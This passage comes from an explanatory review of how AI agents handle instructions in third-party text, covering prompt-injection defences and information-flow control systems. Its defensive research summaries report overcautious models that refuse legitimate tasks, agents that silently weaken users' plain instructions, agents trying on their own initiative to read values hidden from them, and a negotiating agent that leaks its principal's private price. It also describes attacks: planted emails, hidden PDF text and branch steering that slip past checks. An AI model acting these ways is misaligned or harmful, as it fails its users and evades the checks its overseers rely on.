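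Harnesses cause a similar problem. They load most of their context sources in the system role, so anyone who can edit one of those sources may outrank the user, although nobody decided they should.

### Anthropic's ranking of people

Anthropic's constitution ranks the parties who give instructions rather than the passages that contain them, and it treats an instruction from anyone outside its three kinds of principal as information. The two companies agree on the main point, that a stranger's instruction has no authority by itself.

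They differ on how to treat the pasted list. Under Anthropic's scheme, the list's author is a non-principal whether or not the user added quotation marks. That seems closer to what users would expect, but Claude still has to work out from the text alone which sentences the user wrote.

Mowshowitz sees a broader contrast between OpenAI's principles and rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October update, if anything, widened it. Explicit levels are easier to test because a developer can place an instruction at each level and see which one the model follows. They help less in cases their author did not foresee, and third-party text produces many such cases.

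Both documents describe the companies' aims. In tests of the whole Model Spec, including tone and personality, OpenAI measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also reported improvement in respecting the chain of command, but the overall rates do not measure how often a model obeys a stranger.

### How developers train the ranking

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues did influential early work on training models to respect such a ranking. Their method, the instruction hierarchy, trains a model to prioritise a more privileged party's instruction over a less privileged party's when the two conflict. Later methods focused on instructions planted in outside text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a good answer in a conversation that contains a planted instruction. Preference optimisation trains it to favour an answer that serves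 the user over one that serves the attacker.

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (October 2026) found that both methods can make a model too wary. In their main example, a user asks an agent to change a password and to finish the job without further help. The undefended model fetches the verification code through its tools and completes the change, but the defended model stops and asks the user for the code.

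Dhouib and colleagues blame imbalanced training, which repeatedly teaches the model not to follow instructions planted in tool outputs but gives it much less practice in following legitimate guidance found there. The model seems to learn a shortcut: use tool outputs as facts and never act on their guidance. This is close to a literal reading of the developers' own rule that such text is information.

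The RAISED method starts with a frozen copy of the model, which generates small tasks, each with simulated tools, a user request and a program that checks for success. The prompts steer it towards tasks where the agent must act on guidance in a tool output, such as a required next step or a way to recover from an error. The copy solves each task. Then, in a separate call that doesn't include the user's request, it writes an attack and chooses where to insert it in a tool output.

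A second copy of the model then trains on these tasks, with and without the attacks. At each point in the solution, it learns to predict the same next token that the frozen copy predicted when no attack was present. The training minimises

L(θ) = the average over tasks of Σᵢ D(qᵢ ‖ p(· | hᵢ))

Here qᵢ is the frozen copy's probability distribution for token i, based on the clean text. The second copy's distribution is p, and hᵢ is the text that copy has read so far, with or without an attack. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. The legitimate guidance is in both versions of the text, so the training does not teach the model to stop following it.

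The researchers tested RAISED on three open models. With Gemma-4-12B on the AgentDojo test suite, attack success fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the share of tasks completed under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%. On tasks without attacks, the model lost one percentage point with RAISED and seven with SecAlign++, an equally robust method based on preference optimisation. RAISED's objective also changed the model's general behaviour less. On 500 ordinary questions, the trained copy and the original agreed on the most likely next token at 99.3% of positions.

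These results are good, but they cover only attacks written without reference to the defended model. The training attacks also came from a writer who could not see the user's request, so the model may have learned to spot text that doesn't fit the task. Someone who emails an accounts department can guess that its agent handles invoices, and could write instructions that fit. RAISED also treats tool outputs as the only outside text in the context, which leaves out any file that a harness loads in the user or system role.

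### Instructions that the user wants followed

A project's AGENTS.md file is one of the clearest examples of legitimate third-party instructions. Maintainers write it to tell coding agents how to build the project, run its tests and follow its conventions, and many harnesses load it or an equivalent file when a session starts. A visiting developer may never have read the file but would normally want the agent to follow it.

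An agent that ignores a form's directions will fill in the form wrongly. Less formal text can also tell an agent how to do its task. For example, a colleague's comment in a shared document might ask for new totals in a table. If the user has told the agent to deal with the comments, it should update the table. If the user wanted only a summary of the document, it should mention the comment and leave the table alone. The right action depends on the user's request even when the comment and its writer are the same, so a ranking of writers is not enough to decide what the agent should do.

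In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) examined whether coding agents obey such files in real projects. They collected 621 versions of AGENTS.md and similar files from 268 projects, along with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made in those projects. They picked out the explicit, actionable instructions and had a language model write a script to check whether each was followed. They kept a script only if it passed enough test cases and at least one independently written script supported it.

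Agents complied more often than not, but they either followed a given instruction consistently or essentially never followed it. Which instructions they followed varied with the type of instruction and the agent. An average compliance rate would hide this split, and a maintainer can't assume that a legitimate, clearly worded instruction will have any effect. A ban on touching certain files, for example, needs a separate check.

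The study does not establish whether a commit satisfies an instruction because the agent read it or because the agent would have done the same thing anyway, for instance by copying the style of nearby code. The scripts also miss any instruction that leaves no trace in a commit. Controlled evidence from Gloaguen and colleagues, whom Voria and colleagues cite, makes it more likely that the instructions have a real effect. In that work, agents used tools named in a context file far more often than tools not named there. Following the files did not always help, though. Developer-written files slightly raised the rate of solved tasks and AI-written ones slightly lowered it, while costs rose by about 20%.

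### A problem that was not on the page

When a document's content is the task, the boundary between its content and its instructions can disappear. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked the same, but its extractable text also contained a sixth problem, a request for the solver to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a phrase to repeat.

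Both assistants left out the phrase, did not comply with the signing request and did not visibly identify themselves. Both also solved the sixth problem correctly. Claude noted that this problem was in the file's text but not on the printed page, and said it had included the problem for completeness. Codex also noted the discrepancy, and wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as document content, not instructions.

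Howard considers this a failure, because text that the user could not see had enlarged the assignment. But the user did ask for answers to the attached quiz, and the sixth problem was in the attachment. The assistants solved it because they treated it as content. Whether they were right depends on whether "the quiz" means the visible page or the whole file, which is unclear from the request. They did at least disclose the extra problem, which let the user decide. An unrequested answer only adds a few lines to a quiz, but an extra item on a purchase order would cost money.

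Howard ran each assistant once on each version, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

### When the other party talks to the agent

Some agents negotiate with people on a user's behalf. The other party is a non-principal, but the agent still has to talk with them and answer many of their questions. The message role may not do much to distinguish them from the user. OpenAI's user role is meant for end users' messages but can also carry any other material the model should see, so a harness could well put the other party's messages there. The agent then has to learn from its briefing whom it is working for.

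*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) presents a 75-item test of this situation. In one example, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The seller would accept $12,000 but has told the agent to keep that private. A buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, and the agent agrees, adding that the seller is "pretty motivated". No message contains a command that overrides the seller's briefing, so a filter for planted instructions would probably find nothing.

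They count six kinds of failure: revealing a private fact, giving in to pressure, hinting that the principal's position is weak, putting a concession in a document the agent drafts, betraying a third party's confidence, and refusing the principal's own reasonable requests. Counting these refusals as failures keeps a model from scoring well by refusing everything.

The main comparison used 36 items, each under three system prompts, with 13 models and five repetitions. Two other language models judged whether a conversation contained a harmful failure. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases, one was in between, and three failed in at least 53.6%. The table shows what went wrong in the two larger groups, as a share of conversations:

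| | Refused a legitimate request | Revealed private information |
|---|---|---|
| Nine selective models, main items | 14% | 12% |
| Three over-refusing models, main items | 67% | 3% |
| Selective models, new items | 9% | 18% |
| Over-refusing models, new items | 82% | 1% |

A test that counted only leaks would have ranked the over-refusing models first. Li and Shi deliberately included many cooperative requests in the set that the main items came from, which could have exaggerated the gap. But the gap was even wider on the new items, which they balanced across the six kinds of failure and wrote after finishing their own training experiments. On these items, the selective models failed in at most 24% of cases and the over-refusing ones in at least 76%. The selective models leaked more on the new items, though, so the main comparison may somewhat understate their failure rates.

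A system prompt with seven loyalty rules kept all nine selective models at or below 20% but could not bring the over-refusing models into that group. Training smaller models to copy a prompted larger one changed the balance between leaks and refusals but did not improve both. Li and Shi think this trade-off is a structural limit, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from a few methods, and some of the models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills by phone, so the company has an interest in the problem.

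### Ignore every instruction, or follow those the user would endorse?

Suppose a developer has to choose between two simple rules: the agent ignores every instruction in third-party text, or it follows the ones its user would endorse.

| Instruction in the text | Ignore all | Follow what the user would endorse |
|---|---|---|
| A website's request for the code it has just emailed | The task stays unfinished | The agent finishes the task |
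| An AGENTS.md request to run the tests before each commit | The agent skips the tests unless the user also asks for them | The agent runs the tests |
| A hidden sixth problem in a quiz | The agent answers five problems | It answers five or six, depending on its guess |
| A request to turn off two-factor login, on a wiki page the user told the agent to follow | The agent does nothing on the page, including the genuine updates | The agent weakens security if it finds the request plausible |

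The best argument for ignoring all instructions in third-party text is that if the agent follows those that seem reasonable, an attacker can keep rewriting a request until it does. The model that judges the request also has to read the attacker's text to do so. The experiments on role confusion, in which style mattered more than labels, make this a serious worry. A flat rule also doesn't require the agent to work out what the user wants. But it typically leaves some tasks unfinished, such as a password change that stops halfway, and a user who keeps having to finish the agent's work may well switch to a less careful agent.

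An agent that follows the instructions its user would endorse works like a competent human assistant. Someone filling in a form for an employer follows the form's directions but still puts the employer's instructions first. Users also can't authorise every step in advance, because they often don't know that a website will send a code. The rule fails when the model's guess about what the user would endorse replaces the user's decision. An attacker can exploit this, as in the October emails, which asked mail agents to forward an invoice to what looked like the accounts department.

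Models can also misjudge what a user wants when there is no attacker. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or changed the instructions in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. The requests came directly from the user, so the experiment doesn't test third-party text. But if a model sometimes overrides what the user plainly requested, there is reason to doubt that it will reliably infer what the user would endorse. OpenAI's new Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

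The delegation rule in OpenAI's 2025 Spec is better than either. The agent doesn't have to guess the user's wishes, only determine whether the user's request gave this source authority over this decision. For example, a request to change a password covers entering the website's code, but a request to summarise email doesn't cover forwarding any. The rule still leaves hard cases, because most people delegate loosely. Someone who says "follow the wiki page" has not thought about what happens if an intruder edits it. OpenAI gives an example of such a page, with instructions to turn off two-factor login and give outside accounts administrative access, and recommends that the agent stop and ask.

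An agent can also ask too often. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial steps may get into the habit of confirming everything. So the agent should save its questions for steps that are hard to undo or go beyond what the task needs. The model would still make that judgement after reading the attacker's text, so the more dangerous actions also need limits that software enforces outside the model.

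## How can software limit what each writer is able to change?

Software outside the model can block a tool call no matter what led the model to request it. Ideally, a writer's text would have no effect on the actions a developer wants to protect, a property computer scientists call noninterference. For example, a stranger could rewrite an email however they liked, and the assistant would still send the user's report to the same person.

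### Noninterference

In its classical form, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) explains, noninterference concerns whether a change in a protected input can affect an output that somebody observes. For an agent, let u be everything the user and developer wrote, w the text of one outside writer, and P(u, w) the protected part of what the agent does. The writer has no influence on that part if

P(u, w) = P(u, w′) for every pair of texts w and w′.

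Models are partly random, so P is really a probability distribution, and the writer must not be able to change the odds either.

A writer's text cannot affect the actions of an agent that never reads it. Once an agent reads and uses the text, only some actions, or some parts of an action, can stay independent of it. When the office assistant pays an invoice, the amount has to depend on the invoice, but the company account that the money comes from does not. Similarly, a summary of an email has to change when the email changes, but it can still go to the same recipient.

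In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) decided that full noninterference was too restrictive a way to keep data confidential. Under it, an agent that had read anything secret could make almost no tool call whose effects an outsider might observe. Their guarantee therefore covers only data that flows directly into a tool call, not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls or in what order.

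*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a weaker goal, in which the agent's decisions may depend only on the task-relevant content of a text. An agent reviewing a scientific paper, for example, should respond to the paper's contribution and ignore any inserted self-praise. Most users probably want this, but in practice a model that has just read the attacker's text will often decide which content is relevant. Most of the systems below avoid this problem by fixing in advance which actions, or which parts of an action, a source may affect.

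### The Rule of Two

The coarsest limit applies to a whole session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of these three properties within one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection.

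An email that gets an agent to forward private messages depends on all three properties, so removing any one stops the attack. The developer could let the agent read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no private data, or have a person check each draft addressed to an unfamiliar recipient. An agent's configuration can also change during a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems. The web text would still be in its context, but the agent would have no way to send anything out.

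The rule is easy to apply because the developer doesn't need a complete list of writers. The office assistant has all three properties, so it needs either supervision or fewer powers. But the rule applies to the whole session. Like a label on the whole context, it restricts even a payment to a known supplier once the assistant has read one stranger's email. Software can set a finer limit only if it tracks where each value came from.

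### A planner that doesn't read the data

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, keep track of this. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both to Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern. In that pattern, a planner model chooses the tools but does not normally read untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, turns the user's request into a small program before the agent reads any outside data. An interpreter then runs the program and checks its tool calls. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides a tool's result from the planner only if the result is less trusted than what the planner has already read.

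Suppose a user asks FIDES to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service:

1. The planner calls the mail tool. The harness stores the untrusted text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The harness stores the summary in a new variable.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool, with the recipient from the user's request and the name of the summary variable as the message. The harness fills in the text just before the call.

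Text planted in an email could lead the quarantined model to write a false or empty summary. The planted text can't change the recipient, because the planner chose the recipient without reading the email.

FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted" and, as in Biba's model, anything derived from an untrusted input is untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people allowed to read the data. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read text derived from both. An integrity label can also be a set of possible writers, in which case text derived from two sources gets the union of their sets. Taking the union also produces the effective writers of a source in the graph of an agent's reads and writes. A model's output gets the combined labels of everything the model read,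 since FIDES does not try to determine which parts affected the output.

Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. A consequential action may proceed only if trusted data alone produced both the choice of tool and its arguments. Data may leave through a channel only if everyone on that channel is allowed to read it. Developers can make the rules more specific, for example, by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message.

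### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a suite of simulated tasks with planted attacks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. (These counts leave out cases that the researchers reviewed by hand and judged harmless or wrongly scored.) The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

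| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

If the four kinds of task count equally, adding checks to the ordinary agent cuts its completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raises it to 50%. Part of the remaining loss occurs because the model handled variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better still, though no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

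Sequeira and colleagues ran CaMeL on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn suites. It blocked 99.3% of attacks but let only 31.0% of legitimate tasks through, and took an average of 26.6 seconds per run. They compared it with their own system, which took about four seconds, so the test is not neutral, but the direction of the result matches the FIDES figures.

The extra model calls also cost money. *SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow control to browser agents and estimates that each task costs $0.37 to $1.42, depending on the model. The same agents cost $0.17 to $0.66 per task without a defence.

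### One owner for each field

A label of "trusted" or "untrusted" is still fairly crude, because a source may deserve trust for one purpose and not for another. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to extract the tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue in a particular GitHub repository. The PDFs have to supply the spreadsheets' contents, and perhaps some of the issue's text, but they should not affect which repository the agent uses.

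If hidden text in a PDF names a different repository, the resulting tool call looks normal. A list of banned websites doesn't help, because both repositories are on GitHub. The same mistake can happen without an attacker if a skill returns everything it extracted as one long string and the model mistakes a table heading for the repository's name.

Zheng and colleagues built a system called IntentCap, in which each field of an action has exactly one owning source:

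| Source | What it may supply | In the PDF task |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Goal, selected files, destinations, approvals | The two PDFs and the repository |
| Workflow instructions, such as a skill | The procedure | Extract, save, report |
| The tool's definition | The inputs that the tool accepts | The form of a new issue |
| Files and tool results | Observed values | The contents of the tables |

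A language model proposes a "lease", a short-lived permission for one operation. For the repository field, the lease must point to the words in the user's request that the model copied the name from. An ordinary program checks this before the call runs. Since the attacker's repository doesn't appear in the request, the program refuses the call. A lease can narrow what the user authorised but not widen it, and this one expires once the agent has opened the issue.

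The PDF's author therefore can't redirect the issue to a repository the user didn't name. They may still be able to stop the issue from being filed, if their text keeps leading the model to propose the wrong repository and the checker keeps refusing it. So the checker keeps false values out of the field, which is a slightly weaker guarantee than noninterference.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing test suites, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe ones. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. When they merged the four sources into a single trusted context, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). When they merged only two sources, the false accept rate was 43% to 50% in the three combinations they report.

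The 94% is less surprising than it sounds, because a checker that cannot tell the sources apart cannot enforce a rule about them. It does confirm that most of these events looked acceptable apart from where a value came from. The zero calls for more caution, because replayed events can't react to a refusal, and Zheng and colleagues did not test the system end to end with a working agent under attack. They also did not test adaptive attackers, who would study how the system assigns labels and generates leases and then try to mislead it.

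Knowing a value's source isn't always enough. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a wrong value can come from trusted material even without an attack. For example, if a company's own directory lists two people called Alex, the agent may email the one the user didn't mean. The paper's system therefore requires that the source of each sensitive argument be allowed to fill that field and that the user's request authorise the particular value.

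### Limits from a forecast, a policy or past behaviour

Three other systems set limits in different ways. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope for coding agents that hand parts of a job to sub-agents. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a gate that checks each action just before it happens. Agent-Sentry, by Sequeira and colleagues, learns what an agent normally does.

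| | What it limits | Where the limit comes from | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope | The files each sub-agent may change and the commands it may run | The user's request and the project's file names | The harness, and a model's forecast of what the task needs |
| CXI | The fields of an action, its effect and whether it happens at all | A policy that people write for each tool | The policy, the programs that validate values, and the record of what influenced each field |
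| Agent-Sentry | Actions that don't resemble legitimate past ones | Recorded runs of the same agent | The recorded runs, the agent's own account of where values came from, and a judge model |

CapScope makes its forecast before the agent opens any file, so nothing in a file can widen the limit later. Each sub-agent then gets only some of the allowed permissions. In the earlier example, where a test prints a request for a new security key, the sub-agent that runs the tests reads the request but has no permission to change source code. The sub-agent that repairs the code has that permission but never needs to run the test that prints the request.

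Bouras and colleagues ran 75 attacks under each of four conditions. With no restrictions, 47 succeeded. A fixed list of forbidden actions reduced that only to 46, because the attacks asked for ordinary-looking changes to the project. With a policy tailored to the task but shared by all the sub-agents, 33 succeeded. With CapScope, 3 succeeded, all through AGENTS.md. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope, compared with 72 without restrictions, and the average time rose from 145 to 316 seconds.

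This is good evidence for separating the sub-agents' permissions, though it comes from five small Python projects and one model. CapScope can't stop a sub-agent from misusing a permission it legitimately holds. It also allows test commands that run the project's own code, so it needs a sandbox as well. The forecasting model reads the project's file names, which an outsider may have chosen, and the experiment didn't test attacks through them.

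CXI works at a finer level. If an agent reads an error log that an attacker can edit, a small trusted program may take a file path from the log, check it, and release it for use only in the "file path" field of one action. Text from the log can't fill the "approved" field, even if it contains the word "approved". For code changes, the gate checks exactly how the change would affect the project. It also checks that the agent has permission to act at that moment, so an attacker can't use the log to make the agent repeat an authorised action ten times.

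In 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or action getting past the gate. The agent completed 231 of the tasks safely. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't read the model's output, 61 because the change had no authorisation, and 35 because the work wasn't good enough.

Writing the policies takes a lot of work. In the study, someone had to classify each of the 149 fields across 24 tools and other endpoints. An audit of the first version found 18 problems, half of them serious, including that the policy accepted approvals written in ordinary prose. A company that wrote its own policies would presumably make similar mistakes, and the gate would enforce the flawed policies as written.

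Agent-Sentry records where each argument in past runs came from and trains a classifier on the patterns, instead of using hand-written policies. If the classifier is unsure about an action, Agent-Sentry checks a list of values from earlier legitimate runs. If that doesn't settle the matter, a language model compares the action with the user's request. Knowing where an address came from can separate cases that a list of approved addresses cannot. In one test environment, the same colleague is the correct recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others, so a list that records only her address will sometimes be wrong.

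Sequeira and colleagues report that Agent-Sentry blocks 94.3% of successful attacks and allows 95.1% of legitimate runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but they built the rules and the list from the same runs they tested on. On held-out runs, the system blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs. When they trained the classifier only on their own, larger collection of tasks, it blocked 90.9% of attacks on the two suites but allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. An agent's past behaviour is apparently a poor guide when people ask for different things.

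The judge model can also make mistakes. Used alone, it blocked 95.4% of attacks when its prompt was carefully tuned and 75.5% when it wasn't. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the system won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks just like a real one.

### Tracing an action to the text behind it

All of these systems limit what a writer could change, while Gao and colleagues try to find which text actually led to a given tool call. Their tool, AttnLocate, uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word of the context contributes to each word of the output. It combines the weights from many parts of the model, and a small neural network then marks the stretch of context that seems to have guided the call. Ordinary software looks up who supplied that stretch and checks whether they have enough authority for the action.

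AttnLocate can therefore catch instructions that don't look suspicious. In tests with small open models, it detected an average of 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. On the three models Gao and colleagues used for comparison, two scanners that look for suspicious text caught only 51% to 67% of attacks and wrongly flagged 37% to 47% of legitimate calls.

Even 6.7% is a high rate of false alarms for an agent in daily use. If one tool call in a thousand were an attack, the system would raise about 72 false alarms for every attack it caught. Detection also fell as contexts grew, from 97% on those of up to 256 tokens to 86% on those above 2,048, and an agent that has read twenty emails may well have a much longer context than that. The method needs access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a model over the internet can't use it, although the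 vendor could. Gao and colleagues took their attacks from two existing benchmarks and did not write any to evade the detector.

AttnLocate could still be useful for investigating an incident, when a person can look at the marked text and a false alarm wastes a few minutes, but it is much less convincing as an automatic gate.

### Wrong labels

Every system that relies on labels fails if an attacker's text is given the wrong label. The experiments mostly avoid this problem. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels fitted the attacks exactly. A developer building a real agent doesn't know in advance where the attacks will be.

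Labelling whole tools is simple but can easily go wrong. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent, tool and database a fixed label, then uses rules to block an action, allow it or ask the user. No attack succeeded in the paper's benchmarks. However, the paper assumes that the tools are trustworthy, and *Agenra* (2026), which describes another system for checking tool calls, notes that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text an attacker wrote. The label therefore has to describe the text's writers as well as the tool.

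Labels can also go wrong while the agent is working. Suppose a program starts with "urgent = no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the program skips that line, and "no" keeps its trusted label even though the email determined the answer. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, CaMeL's interpreter can miss such dependencies. Agent-Sentry has a more basic problem because it asks the model where each value came from, and the model may be mistaken or influenced by an attacker. The system partly compensates by checking whether the value appears in the source the model named.

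### Text the user pastes in

Most of these designs trust whatever the user types. By default, FIDES gives the user's whole message its most trusted label, so a passage the user has copied from a website gets the user's authority. This is the same problem as the pasted productivity tips in OpenAI's Model Spec, except that the software can't use judgement. It would accept a recipient's address from the pasted passage the same way as one the user had typed.

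*AgentSecBench* counts any text copied from an external system as untrusted. That is the right rule, but the harness needs some way to recognise such text. If IntentCap can't establish where part of a message came from, as with a pasted document, it doesn't let that part fill any field that carries authority. Someone who pasted in an invoice and wrote "pay this" would probably have to enter the payee separately.

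That would annoy people, but it seems reasonable for payments. For less serious actions, the program where the user types could mark pasted passages, so that the harness doesn't have to infer which text was pasted. This wouldn't help with text that a user copies out by hand from a letter or a phone call, though the user has at least read or heard it.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

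In some tasks, the next step depends on what the agent reads. A user might ask an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. FIDES can handle this by having the quarantined model answer only yes or no, which gives the people who wrote the emails one bit of influence over the plan. A further query extracts the date and participants. The quarantined model could also choose from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main evaluation, so the completion rates above don't show how well they work.

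By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks depend on data in this way, compared with 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES labels the file untrusted because of who could have written it, so it blocks most of these tasks, as its designers intended. The label doesn't record whether the user meant to rely on the file. In these tasks the user did delegate the decision to it, so under OpenAI's delegation rule the agent might be right to proceed.

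The problem is worse for agents that operate a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents, whose plans must allow for whatever may appear on the screen. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. In 24 of those 40 branches, a model's answer determined which path the agent took. Even if the program fixes every possible path in advance, whoever controls the screen can still influence which one the agent takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this "branch steering" and lists it as a reason its own system falls short of noninterference.

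A developer can make an exception by endorsing untrusted data, which means deliberately treating it as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves a form of noninterference for agents' plans, if developers label the sources correctly and keep a check at every sensitive tool. For plans with no endorsements, the guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls the model. A plan that endorses untrusted data can carry that data past the checks, and both attacks that succeeded in the paper's tests got through this way. But the planner decides what to endorse before it reads any untrusted text.

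Better system design reduces the need for exceptions but doesn't remove it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the burden of enforcement changes with how many agents there are, how they are connected and how tools are divided. Balancing direct communication with isolation helped, but only up to a point, beyond which someone has to decide which restrictions to relax. In the *SPIDES* tests, agents often tried to relax restrictions on their own initiative by asking to read values the system had hidden.

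### Tired approvers

When a rule blocks something useful, most of these systems can request a person's approval. *ClawGuard* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls, measured how much this helps on web, operating-system and programming tasks. The agent kept 87.4% of its original performance when the researchers rejected every request for approval, and 95.1% when they allowed up to three per task. Web tasks needed the most approvals because the agent visits many different pages.

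These figures measure the benefit of approving legitimate requests. They don't show how often a busy person would also approve an attacker's request. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", and Meta says an agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning.

The CapScope experiment suggests how approval requests could pile up. In 34 of the 75 runs, the model tried to carry out the attacker's instruction, and in 27 of those it tried more than once. Bouras and colleagues had turned approvals off, so the software automatically refused any call that the agent's permissions didn't cover. With approvals on, some of those attempts could have become requests to the user. Answering "no" might end the series, but a user who clicked "yes" to dismiss the request would have given the agent the one permission the attacker needed. Bouras and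 colleagues did not measure how people respond.

Besides asking users for approval less often, developers can make each request more specific. CapScope adds one permission at a time when a user approves a request, which limits the damage from a careless click. The request could also show the value at issue and its source, for example that the payee's account number came from an unknown sender's email. A system that tracks provenance already has that information when it blocks the call.

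## What influence is left to a writer whose instructions are ignored?

Suppose the office assistant ignores every instruction in outside text, and software controls which fields each source may fill. A hotel's web page can still affect which hotel the assistant books, because the assistant has to get the price and location from somewhere. A writer who gives no instructions can influence an agent in four ways: by supplying false or selective facts, controlling which options it sees, wording one option more attractively, or setting an example that it copies. A filter that looks for commands won't detect any of these.

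### False, selective and irrelevant facts

One convincing page may be enough to plant a false fact. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that search for documents and write reports, and found that even limited exposure to misleading documents could lead them to false conclusions. The apparent authority of the institution behind a document affected the results, but adding more misleading documents had no consistent extra effect.

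A one-sided selection can mislead an agent even if no item in it is false. In *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, Usman (2026) had small open models read 50 posts about remote work and then choose a company policy. Llama 3.2-3B always chose "remote-first" after a balanced selection. When 40 posts favoured the office and 10 were neutral, it chose a hybrid policy in 34 of 50 runs. This weakness is far from universal, though. A small Gemma model chose the hybrid policy every time, and three current GPT-5.6 agents showed no statistically clear effect from 45 one-sided documents.

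Irrelevant text can change a model's decision. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five open models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. The models also read reviews of things that were not on the list, such as packaging. When the reviews covered the wrong product, the probability of choosing it rose by 19.2 percentage points if they praised it and by 17.1 points if they criticised it. Which product the reviews covered apparently mattered more than whether they praised or criticised it.

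### Wrong answers that look right

Many tests of prompt injection use goals unrelated to the user's task, such as making the model print a slogan. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model could refuse such goals and still accept a small change to a correct answer. In their example, a user wants a workshop announcement based on planning notes that give a 10 a.m. start time. An attacker adds an instruction to the notes to change the time to 11 a.m. and leave everything else alone.

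Their benchmark, NTBench, starts with a correct answer to each task. A language model writes similar answers that contain an error or something harmful, along with instructions that ask for them. Gong and colleagues tested seven models, allowed three attempts per case, and counted a case as a success if any attempt worked. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates among the seven models, in percent:

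| | Unrelated goal | Wrong answer close to the right one | Harmful answer close to the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as summaries | 0.3–15.5 | 9.6–51.3 | 4.1–32.8 |
| AgentDojo (agent tasks) | 1.5–5.9 | 7.5–32.4 | 2.8–12.8 |
| AgentDyn (agent tasks) | 0–6.3 | 16.5–43.4 | 4.0–21.1 |

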